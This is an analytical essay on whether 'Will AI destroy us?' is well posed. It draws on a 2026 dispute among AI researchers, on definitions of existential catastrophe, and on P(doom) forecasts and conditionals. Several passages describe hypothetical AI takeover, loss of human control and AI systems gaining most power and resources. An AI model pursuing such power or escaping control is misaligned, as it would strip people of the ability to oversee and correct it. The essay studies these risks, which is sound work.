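# Is "Will AI destroy us?" a well-posed question? The main ways of stating AI risk and what follows from each

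## The question and what makes a question well posed

"Will AI destroy us?" is an everyday way of asking about existential risk from artificial intelligence, the danger of an outcome that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Writers have asked versions of the question since the nineteenth century, and governments, pollsters and AI companies took it up in the 2020s. The probabilities people give range from zero to near certainty. Much of that range reflects real disagreement about machines and people, but some of it arises because the question doesn't specify what would count as destruction, what would cause it, by when, or whether anyone would try to prevent it.

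### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the mathematician Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent about three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He wrote in a thread on the social network X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him in a post. CBS News's *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that Hubinger personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

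Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to act as people intend. Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. A superintelligence is a system more capable than the most capable humans, and none exists yet.

Coxon's thread passed 150 million views, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. A Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Most of the critics who argued at any length called the claim either guesswork or marketing.

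The guesswork complaint is about numbers like Hubinger's, which insiders call P(doom), after the notation for the probability of an event. A P(doom) is one person's probability that AI leads to an existentially bad outcome, though speakers often don't say which outcome they mean. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that most listeners take "10%" from a head of alignment science as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists arguing about COVID, by contrast, had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms. Gold allows that private probabilities can help a person compare and revise beliefs, but objects to announcing them in public as though they were based on data. The newsletter Big Technology went further and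 called the risk "completely unquantifiable".

If that is right, it applies to low estimates as well as high ones. The Tribune's *AI debate over humanity's future* quotes Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying there was a "0 per cent chance" of the end of the world by 2030. That is also a probability estimate, and a very confident one, but it is based on no more observed extinctions than Hubinger's figure.

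Some critics see the warnings as marketing. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argued that companies seeking enormous sums of capital need to be selling enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) was harsher, calling the warnings a fantasy that distracts from damage AI already does. Big Technology countered that the warnings would be very poor marketing, since they invite hearings and pauses just as both companies prepare to sell shares to the public. Coxon answered the charge by pointing out that he left two months before his equity in Anthropic would have vested.

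That sacrifice is decent evidence that he meant what he wrote, but little evidence that he is right. Similarly, the suspicion that a company profits from a warning is little evidence that the warning is false. Serazio concedes that the risks can be real and the warnings can still sell. Motive still matters more here than it would in a dispute over measurements, because the available evidence is mostly expert judgement.

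The main statements of AI risk concern different things. Coxon's famous sentence reports what people in the AI labs believe, and it uses the word "could". In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, accepted Coxon's account of the thinking inside the two companies but rejected the prediction. He added that he had never seen anyone from that camp explain with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would go from wanting control to killing everyone.

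The dates also differ. Coxon's "end of the decade" means roughly 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to September 2036. If all of Hubinger's 10% falls after 2030, he and Huang do not contradict each other, though Hubinger probably puts some of it earlier, since he opened his post by saying that Coxon was correct. In a later interview quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon said that by the end of 2027 "things could be out of control already". Loss of control is a different event from everyone's death, and could come years before it or without it. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, included a wider range of outcomes. In a post quoted in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*, he wrote of human extinction "or similarly bad" results.

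"AI" in the question could also refer to either current or future systems. Coxon told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction, because they are not intelligent enough to outwit people on that scale. In a follow-up quoted in Western Standard's *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'*, Hubinger wrote that his worry was "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", a process in which AI systems build better AI systems. So both men accept the objection that today's chatbots cannot kill everyone.

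Coxon also attached a condition that the headlines left out. In an interview for Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he said he was a "doomer" if the word means someone who thinks "we're going to die if we don't change what we're doing". A person can hold that view and still expect humanity to survive, if they expect that change to happen. Some critics worry about people instead of AI. Franzen (2026) wrote in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that any AI powerful enough to threaten the species would also be intelligent enough to value its existence, and that he feared humans who would use AI to hurt and kill one another. Much of his article addresses the separate question of misuse, which is harm that people cause on purpose, although its title reads like a denial of Hubinger's claim.

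### From Butler to the 2023 statement

The ambiguity goes back at least to 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler published a newspaper letter called *Darwin among the Machines*, which described machines as the successors of humanity. Butler thought machines would treat humans as humans treat horses and dogs, and that humans would perhaps live rather comfortably. He did not expect the machines to kill anyone. Most people today would call that disempowerment, where humans survive but permanently lose the ability to decide their own future.

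Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, took up this idea in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He expected machines to surpass human abilities and at some stage to take control, and he referred his listeners to Butler. In a 1960 article in *Science*, Norbert Wiener, the American founder of cybernetics, described a cause, the problem now called misalignment. He warned that if people set a machine going and cannot interfere with it quickly enough, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

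I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, explained how machine intelligence could grow quickly. His 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a private note of 1998, which the journalist James Barrat later published, Good suspected that "survival" should be "extinction".

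In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom then grouped extinction with any other event that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* applied the idea to AI at length. After Bostrom, a writer could warn of "existential catastrophe" without predicting that anyone would die, though many readers still took such warnings as predictions of death.

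In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

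The sentence has 22 words, and what it leaves out helps to explain the list of signatories. It gives no probability or date, and it doesn't specify whether a misaligned system would do the killing or a person with a weapon that AI helped to design. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% can both sign it. An open letter two months earlier contained a specific demand that readers could accept or refuse, a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. The May statement established that many prominent people considered the danger worth serious attention, but it is weak evidence of what they expected to happen.

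### Four tests

In this report, a question is well posed if it has one fixed meaning, its presuppositions are true, its answer stays the same when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, and its answer bears on a choice. These four conditions draw on decision analysis, logic and mathematics, but the grouping is this report's own and is not an established definition in any of those fields.

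Fixed meaning comes first because the others depend on it. Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who named decision analysis in the 1960s, imagined a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future, including the reading of every instrument, but won't make judgements for anyone. She would have to ask what you mean by "Will tomorrow be warm?", but she could tell you at once whether the thermometer at the airport will read above 25 degrees at noon.

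"Will AI destroy us?" fails this test because the clairvoyant would not know whether to say yes if she saw Butler's comfortable, domesticated humans. Hubinger's version does much better, since the clairvoyant could look at September 2036 and see whether anyone is alive. But it would still be unclear whether AI had killed everyone if they died after a government released a virus that an AI system had designed. Franzen would presumably blame the government.

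The clairvoyant needs no data or model, so a question can pass the test even if nobody alive has a reliable way to answer it. In the dispute about guesswork, Gold attacks the quality of the evidence behind an answer. His objection may well be correct, but "Will AI kill all humans by September 2036?" would still have a definite meaning.

Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, in *The Logic of Questions and Answers* (1976), say that a question presupposes a statement when the question can have a true answer only if the statement is true. The standard example is "Have you stopped smoking?", which presupposes that the person used to smoke. If they never did, "yes" and "no" are both misleading, and the sensible reply is to correct the questioner.

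The yes-or-no question "Will AI destroy us?" assumes fairly little, because someone who thinks superintelligence will never arrive can still answer "no". Some proposed replacements, such as "How will AI kill us?" and "When will AI take over?", assume more, because they take for granted that it will. The usual fix is to state the assumption as a condition, as in "If superintelligence arrives, what then?" To many people, though, "Will AI destroy us?" does suggest that the outcome is already settled and people can only wait to find out. Coxon rejects that idea with the phrase "if we don't change what we're doing".

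Stability under rewording borrows from mathematics, where "well posed" is a technical term that goes back to the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard. A problem is well posed in his sense if a solution exists, if there is only one, and if a small change in the data produces only a small change in the solution. The last condition can fail badly. Hadamard's own example uses Laplace's equation, u_xx + u_yy = 0, which describes among other things a steady temperature u across a flat plate. Along the edge y = 0, set u = 0 and set its slope u_y = (1/n) sin(nx). The solution is then

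u(x, y) = (1/n²) sin(nx) sinh(ny).

As n increases, the data on the edge shrink towards zero. If they were exactly zero, the solution would be zero everywhere. But sinh(ny) grows exponentially with n, so at any fixed distance from the edge the swings in u grow without limit. An error in the edge data too small to measure can therefore cause an arbitrarily large error in the solution.

An everyday counterpart is a surgeon who tells one patient that 90 in 100 people survive an operation and another that 10 in 100 die. The facts are the same, but patients who hear about deaths are less willing to go ahead. The comparison with Hadamard is loose, because the instability in his example comes from the problem, while here it comes from the people answering. The clairvoyant would give both patients the same prognosis. This instability still matters a good deal for AI, because most of what anyone can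 collect on the subject is people's answers.

The test applies only to equivalent wordings. "By 2030" and "within ten years" are different questions, so a careful forecaster may give them different numbers. Psychologists following Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman often reserve the word "framing" for equivalent descriptions like the surgeon's. Media scholars use it more broadly, for selecting some aspects of a situation over others. This report uses the broad sense, in which a framing is a way of stating a problem that selects the outcome, cause, actor and time that matter. Franzen and Hubinger differ in framing in this sense.

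Howard's work also covers relevance to a choice. In decision analysis, information has value only if some possible answer would change what you do. If carrying an umbrella is 1 unit of bother and getting soaked is 10, carrying it makes sense whenever the chance of rain is above 1 in 10. Two forecasters who disagree over 40% and 60% give you no reason to change your decision, since you would carry the umbrella either way. A disagreement over 5% and 15% matters because you would carry it only if the higher forecast were right.

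No AI policy is sure to remove all of the risk. Let p be the probability of the disaster, L the loss if it happens, r the fraction of the risk that a measure removes, and C the value of what people give up for it. The measure is worth taking when r × p × L is greater than C. Public argument about P(doom) concerns only p. Coxon has floated a temporary ban on improving the capabilities of models, and whether that is wise depends at least as much on r and C as on p. We would need to know how much danger the ban would remove, given that some developers might ignore it, and what people would give up while it lasted. Hubinger's 10% doesn't tell us either. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares trading such percentages to a late-night dormitory conversation, which is unkind but has some basis when the number isn't tied to a decision.

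A poorly posed question doesn't make the danger smaller. Someone at the edge of a frozen pond who asks "Is the ice safe?" hasn't said who will cross, where or when. The ice may still be two centimetres thick, and the right response is to find out who wants to cross and to drill a hole to check its thickness. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* quotes a post in which Coxon admitted a similar difficulty, calling it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" of how AI would end humanity. Marcus can fairly hold that against the argument, and it is a reason to press for a more specific claim, but it is poor evidence that AI won't end humanity.

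## What "destroy us" can mean

Someone who puts the chance that AI destroys us at 15% might mean that everyone dies, or that many people survive but no longer run the world. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, separates four outcomes that are often given the same name. Most of the paper is about how humanity might survive, but its definitions are useful on their own.

Extinction means that no humans remain. Near-extinction means that some people survive, but the population stays drastically smaller for thousands of years. Loss of autonomy means that AI systems are so dominant that humans can't make meaningful choices or control their future. Loss of control means that AI systems hold political power over humanity but may leave people much freedom in their personal lives.

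The three philosophers use "existential risk" for extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy, but not for mere loss of control. They look a few thousand years ahead. They say readers can substitute other terms because their argument doesn't depend on the choice, though doom will be less likely under a stricter definition. They suggest "P(gloom)" for readers who care more about catastrophes in which AI kills millions of people or more. Such a catastrophe need not be any of the four outcomes, because humanity could lose a hundred million people and recover within a century.

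A fifth outcome is milder than any of these. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described it in a comment on *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. In his scenario, AI systems negotiate for legal rights, compete peacefully in the economy, and respect the clearest kinds of human property. They eventually acquire most power and resources through their own labour, without killing anyone. People now alive might live full and prosperous lives, but AI systems would own nearly everything, including whatever lies beyond Earth. Greenblatt counts this as an existential catastrophe, but grants that other people may consider it less bad.

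The order of severity is only rough. Near-extinction comes higher on the list, but I expect many people would prefer a world of five million free survivors to one in which AI systems keep eight billion humans as livestock. The line between loss of autonomy and loss of control is also unclear. If AI rulers decided about war, energy and whether humans may leave Earth, but never interfered with whom people marry or what work they do, you could argue either way about whether humans had lost control of their destiny.

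A forecaster's definition of doom can affect her P(doom) more than her beliefs about machines do. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give extinction 4%, near-extinction 2%, loss of autonomy 9%, and loss of control without any of the others 15%. If doom means only extinction, her P(doom) is 4%. Including near-extinction raises it to 6%, adding loss of autonomy raises it to 15%, and adding loss of control raises it to 30%. She could therefore report 4% or 30% without changing her mind. Two people can also both say 15% but disagree about what is likely, if one means the chance that everyone dies and the other means the chance that everyone lives under machine government.

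### Four ways to define existential catastrophe

"Existential catastrophe" is meant to cover outcomes about as bad as extinction. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom refined his earlier definition of an existential risk to one that threatens either to wipe out Earth's intelligent life prematurely or to drastically and permanently ruin its "potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord shortened this in his 2020 book *The Precipice* to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord doesn't list extinction separately because an extinct species has no potential left.

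Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys four approaches to a definition, and each meets a difficulty.

The simplest definition equates existential catastrophe with human extinction. But humanity will go extinct eventually, at the latest when the universe can no longer support life, so the definition has to specify premature extinction. This definition also leaves out outcomes that seem about as bad. Greaves lists a nuclear war that leaves a small population at subsistence level for good, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people Earth can support.

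A broader approach defines an existential catastrophe as any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by what the world would lose if humanity went painlessly extinct today. If events are judged by their actual results, trivial acts can qualify. Suppose you help someone across the road, the delay changes which children are later born, and a century later one of them becomes permanent dictator of the world. Helping the pedestrian was then an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks we could accept this verdict, strange as it sounds, because nobody could have foreseen the result and it gives us no reason to abandon pedestrians. The definition is also hard to apply in practice. Shortly after an AI-backed takeover, nobody could be sure that it was an existential catastrophe, because the regime might still fall.

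Expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities, avoids waiting for the result. On this approach an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)].

Here V is the value of the future, E(V) is its expected value now, E_C(V) is its expected value if C happens, and E_X(V) is its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly goes extinct. The number α is a "large fraction", and Greaves would accept either 50% or 90%. Suppose the future is worth 100 in expectation and extinction would reduce that to 0. An AI takeover that reduced it to 30 would lose 70, so it would be an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%.

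The phrase "if C happens" is hard to interpret here. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that powerful AI has made permanent. Only the inner circle knows it is permanent, and everyone else hopes to overthrow it until they find out. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, but on a simple reading the discovery is an existential catastrophe too, because the news makes the expected value of the future collapse. Greaves proposes counting only what an event would cause, not what it would merely reveal. Under this approach, called counterfactual imaging, the discovery doesn't change the chance of a permanent dictatorship.

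We also need to know which probabilities to use. Greaves prefers the probabilities that the evaluator's evidence supports. Another option is to use objective chances, which John F. Kennedy seemed to have in mind when he put the chance of war in the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. That requires choosing the level of description, such as psychology or political science, at which those chances exist.

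Bostrom and Ord take the remaining approach and define the catastrophe as a loss of potential. If potential means the best future that is still possible, hardly anything destroys it. A world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown leaves that future possible, yet the definition should surely cover it. Potential could also mean how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as it could. That assumes the dictatorship away, because humanity does not act wisely in a permanent dictatorship. Greaves argues that the reading that works makes potential depend on how likely the good futures are, and that takes us back to expected value.

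Greaves ultimately favours "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". The word "permanent" excludes an unrealistic case in which a sadist creates and tortures an astronomical number of people during this century, after which life returns to normal.

Whether Greenblatt's peaceful outcome counts depends entirely on V, even though the inequality stays the same. Suppose value consists of happy lives across all the galaxies that Earth's descendants could reach, and the AI systems do nothing worthwhile with their share. Humanity's loss is then nearly as great as in extinction. If value consists of how well people on Earth live, there may be no loss at all.

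### What precision costs

Forecasters need a definition they can apply without first settling ethical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, ran into this problem when it brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues first wanted a definition close to Ord's. After interviewing experts, they still had no satisfactory test for whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" had arrived or humanity's potential was gone, so they chose thresholds instead.

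One study defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. Collapse means that, starting before 2100, either world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the human population stays below 1 million, for at least a million years. The economic threshold is about 1% of world GDP in 2022, which was roughly $100 trillion.

Howard's clairvoyant could answer this question immediately, but the definition leaves out much of what worries people. Greenblatt estimated that it covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. By default he expects a takeover to come with a massively expanding economy, and he expects whoever is in power to keep some humans alive. Because GDP doesn't depend on who runs the factories, a world in which AI systems own everything and hold two million people captive could pass both tests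 for a million years and not count as an existential catastrophe in the study.

One researcher's "quarter" is a guess about the future, and the worried experts who advised the institute had thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the possible outcomes. As a check, the institute also asked about a less extreme outcome, the death of more than 60% of humans within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic put the probability of this at 1%, compared with 0.12% for existential catastrophe, and the median concerned participant put it at 32%, compared with 20%. The two groups remained far apart, so the severe definition can't explain most of their disagreement, though it does make the sceptics' estimate look much smaller.

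Asking about takeover directly was no easier. The institute asked when AI would have displaced humans as the main force determining what happens. Greenblatt pointed out that this might include cases where people choose to rely on AI advisers that truly serve their interests, or slowly enhance themselves until they are AIs. Rosenberg and colleagues agreed that their question was highly imperfect. A better version would need to say that people never intended the AI systems in control to be their successors, or that the people who appointed them would come to regret it. Greenblatt thought it unfortunate that the wording had to be so complicated.

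The table applies three of the definitions to the five outcomes.

| Outcome | Cappelen and colleagues | Rosenberg and colleagues | Bostrom and Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless worthy successors remain |
| Near-extinction | Yes | Only below the thresholds | Yes, if permanent |
| Loss of autonomy | Yes | Only below the thresholds | Yes, if permanent |
| Loss of political control | No | Only below the thresholds | Depends on what the AI rulers do |
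| Good human lives, most resources with AI | No, if people keep their autonomy | No | Depends on what the AI systems do with the rest |

### Who "us" is

The word "us" could mean the people now alive, the human species, our descendants in some wider sense, or whatever has the value that makes humanity worth saving. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that "humanity" is harder to define than it seems, and that what we take it to mean depends on what we value about humans.

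Two hypothetical cases show how these meanings differ. Suppose AI companions become so absorbing that people stop having children. Everyone now alive reaches a contented old age, and the species then dies out because of AI, though AI has killed nobody. Or suppose that people gradually replace their brains with more durable hardware, keeping their memories and friendships. A biologist would record the extinction of *Homo sapiens*, but the people themselves might not think anything bad had happened.

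Greaves thinks the disappearance of the human species need not matter in itself. It would be no cause for concern, for example, if our descendants evolved into another species. Replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view either, provided the AI was intelligent and sentient, meaning capable of experiences such as pleasure and pain. Even a takeover by AI that felt nothing might not be a catastrophe if the AI later created large numbers of other beings with good lives. The forum post *Existential risks are not just about humanity* likewise ties existential catastrophe to the potential of humanity or its descendants to achieve whatever turns out to be valuable, which may include the welfare of other beings.

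So an AI system could kill every person on Earth and, on some careful definitions, cause no existential catastrophe. Most people who ask whether AI will destroy us would be surprised to hear "no" for that reason. Coxon and Hubinger, the Anthropic researchers whose warnings started the September dispute, avoided this problem by talking about AI killing all humans. That wording leaves out the other outcomes, but people can understand it without first deciding which machines are worthy successors.

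### Does the definition smuggle in an ethics?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that the standard definitions depend on a contested moral outlook they call the techno-utopian approach. They identify three parts of this outlook. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, including that of people who might exist later. Transhumanism sees value in moving beyond the present human form. Strong longtermism holds that, in at least some situations, we ought to choose whatever will have the best effects on the far future.

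Cremer and Kemp's clearest evidence is Bostrom's 2013 paper, which treats a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. A society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technical progress would therefore belong in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone soon. Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people would accept this, and cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They acknowledge that an unpopular view can still be true, but think it risky to let one small group decide, by its own values, which dangers the rest of humanity should worry about.

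Ord's definition looks more neutral, because it doesn't specify what humanity's potential is. He proposes that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" about what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp answer that we can't know whether our potential is safe until we have decided what it is. They allow that an asteroid strike would remove plausibly good options on almost any view, and that most people would agree extinction is worth avoiding. They propose studying the probability of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of human extinction and of different kinds of society. Public discussion also mixes the two. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from all causes over the next century at one in six, and journalists have repeatedly reported it as the chance of extinction.

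The natural reply is that every definition of harm involves a view about what is bad. Greaves points out that people discuss these events because they would be so terrible. Anyone who replaces the moral language with descriptive language has to rely on their own beliefs about which events matter most. The Forecasting Research Institute's thresholds contain no moral words, but someone still chose to count people and dollars and not freedom. Even treating extinction as a harm involves a value judgment. On some ethical views, preventing suffering has such high priority that an early end to humanity may not be bad, and some people think animals would be better off without us. Cremer and Kemp concede much of this, writing that risk analysis will always be at least partly value-laden.

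I think the reply shows that no definition can be value-free, but it doesn't answer their more modest complaint. People who disagree about whether extinction would be bad can still agree about whether it has happened. They can't do that with "loss of potential", because its definition depends on the values they disagree about. So people with different values can still argue over a shared estimate of extinction risk, even though the decision to estimate it reflects somebody's priorities.

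### Giving each outcome its own number

The term p(doom) leaves these choices unstated. The forum post *Stop talking about p(doom)* complains that it can refer to AI killing us within ten years, AI killing us within two centuries, our dying shortly after someone builds a superintelligence, or about ten other things. People who think they disagree about one probability may be discussing different events. One commenter suggested dropping the general idea of existential risk in most cases and estimating the probability of clearer outcomes, such as extinction or a given fall in population, GDP or an index of democracy.

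Paul Christiano had done something similar in a 2023 post. He estimated a 22% chance of AI takeover, meaning that AI systems govern the world and neither share our values nor care much about helping us. Of those 22 points, 15 were for takeover by systems that humans build, and 7 for takeover by smarter systems that those systems build later. He also gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years after AI becomes powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 of those points, and other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, for the remaining 9.

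His highest estimate was a 46% chance that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years. This is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other failures, including a permanent dystopia or people driving themselves crazy. A journalist could therefore have reported Christiano's P(doom) as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, and defended any of them. By his estimate, most people survive at least the first decade in roughly half of the takeover cases.

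Separate numbers make a forecast clearer but not more reliable. Christiano called his figures best guesses, said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another, and told readers to treat them as having half a significant figure. He wrote the post largely because people had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* quotes him telling the podcast Bankless that he saw perhaps a 10 to 20% chance of AI taking over and leaving many or most people dead. The headline gives only the top of that range and replaces "many or most" people dead with "apocalypse".

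Christiano also made a similar slip. When he added up the 46%, he labelled the 9% for mass death without takeover "extinction". After a reader asked what he meant by dying, he explained that "most" meant more than half of humanity, and admitted that he had been imprecise in treating most people dying and extinction as nearly the same. His definition of most people dying would be met even if three billion people survived, about as many as were alive in 1960.

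## What "will" asks for: a forecast, a warning or a conditional

People who agree that "destroy us" means everyone dies can still understand "will" differently. Suppose a friend says, "You'll miss your train." She may be estimating your chances from the time and the traffic. She may have just seen the doors close, so nothing you do now will help. Or she may want you to hurry and hope you prove her wrong. "AI will destroy us" can likewise be a forecast, a claim that the outcome is inevitable, or a warning. A warning is usually a conditional with the "if" left out, since your friend means that you'll miss the train if you don't leave now.

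*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claims that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. This conditional claim doesn't include a probability that anyone will build it. A reader who is 95% sure the claim is right, but sees only a 10% chance that anyone builds such a system, should put the risk by this route at 9.5%. A critic who replies that superintelligence is centuries away may be right, but that doesn't contradict the claim. To contradict it, the critic would have to argue that someone could build superintelligence with such methods without everyone dying.

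### The forecast and the difference a policy makes

Some invented numbers show how the forecast relates to the conditionals behind it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that governments impose strict limits on AI development. With the limits, the risk of extinction is 2%, and without them it is 20%. The unconditional forecast is the average of the two risks, weighted by how likely each situation is:

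0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.8%.

An insurer or a curious bystander might want the 12.8%, but a minister deciding whether to impose the limits needs the 18-point difference between 20% and 2%, which nobody can work out from the 12.8% alone.

| Hypothetical forecaster | Chance of limits | Risk with limits | Risk without limits | Forecast | Difference limits make |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40% | 2% | 20% | 12.8% | 18 points |
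| More hopeful about governments | 90% | 2% | 20% | 3.8% | 18 points |
| Thinks limits are useless | 40% | 12.8% | 12.8% | 12.8% | None |

One of the two forecasters who say 12.8% agrees with the one who says 3.8% about how dangerous AI is and how much limits would help, and disagrees only about politics. The two who say 12.8% should vote in opposite ways on limits if limits have any downside.

In the earlier rule that r × p × L should exceed C, p must be the risk without the measure. In the original example, p is 20% and r is 90%, because the limits remove 18 of those 20 percentage points. A minister who used the published forecast of 12.8% for p would conclude that the limits remove only 11.5 points.

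How likely an outcome is and whether anyone can prevent it are separate questions. A star exploding close to Earth is extremely improbable, but nobody could do anything about it, while a driver speeding towards a cliff is in great danger but can still brake. Fatalism about AI is the belief that no policy makes any difference, so someone who puts the risk at 80% need not be a fatalist.

Conditional probabilities can also mislead a minister if they don't reflect the limits' effects. People who call an ambulance are more likely to die that day than people who don't, but calling doesn't cause their deaths. Governments might adopt strict limits only after an accident showed that AI was very dangerous. Extinction could then be more common in futures with limits than in futures without them, even if the limits saved many lives.

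"Without limits" is also hard to define. An asteroid has a natural baseline, in which nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline because it exists only if people build it, and companies already work on making their systems controllable, since customers want products that follow instructions. A useful conditional therefore has to specify how much safety work would happen even without limits.

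### Predictions that change the outcome

A public forecast can affect the event it describes. The sociologist Robert Merton, who popularised the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because depositors hear it will fail and rush to withdraw their money. A forecast can also be self-defeating, as when a warning of a measles outbreak leads so many parents to vaccinate their children that the outbreak never comes.

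The forecaster may then look foolish. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, notes that people who dismiss warnings about superintelligence often think of earlier panics such as Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived. Very little went wrong, but companies and governments had spent years repairing their software, which may be why.

Suppose that each percentage point of announced AI risk raises the chance of strict limits by 4 points, and that the risks with and without limits remain 2% and 20%. If a trusted forecaster announces 20%, the chance of limits becomes 80% and the actual risk falls to 5.6%. If she then corrects her announcement to 5.6%, the chance of limits drops to 22.4% and the risk goes back up to about 16%. Only one announcement p matches the risk that results from it:

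p = 0.20 − 0.18 × 4p, so p ≈ 11.6%.

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a self-consistent forecast of this kind exists under fairly general conditions, chiefly that a small change in the announcement never causes a sudden jump in the result. Merton's bank example has two such forecasts, because the bank survives if everyone expects calm and fails if everyone expects panic.

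Predicting that someone is bound to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) could help bring it about. Nielsen, a physicist at the Astera Institute, describes a strategy that often takes the form "ASI is inevitable, it's best to ride it out". People who accept this go to work on alignment at the leading companies. He argues that their work makes the systems more attractive as products and brings superintelligence closer.

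In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen objects more generally to treating the future of technology as fixed. He argues that even if the early steps are close to inevitable, the number of possible designs later grows so fast that people will never invent most of them. What they invent depends heavily on their ideas and institutions. He applies this to Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that there are cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity. Nielsen would rather ask how vulnerable the world is, since the answer changes with what people build and how they govern it.

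P(doom) encourages the habit he criticises. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* complained that people treat the number like a constant of physics, although effective global regulation might make it much lower. The forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reports that Yudkowsky, who is about as worried as anyone, also advises against the term.

A forecaster can fairly reply that her number already includes her expectations about regulation, as the 12.8% does. Most people's choices barely affect the risk, so they lose little by treating the number as fixed. But a government or the head of an AI company can't reasonably treat it that way, because their decisions are among the things the forecaster was trying to predict.

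### The case against giving a number

All these calculations assume that someone has a probability worth using. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody does. They object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction, though not to their use as an academic exercise or a guide to private decisions. Their reason is that a democratic government owes the people it restricts a justification they could accept, and a forecaster's hunch doesn't provide one. They consider three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic.

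One way to support a forecast is to point to a reference class, a set of similar past events. Car insurers, for example, use the accident records of similar drivers. Even an event without an exact precedent can belong to a reference class. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the eurozone would have been the first of its kind but one of many failed negotiations. For AI, people have suggested using extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps us estimate whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

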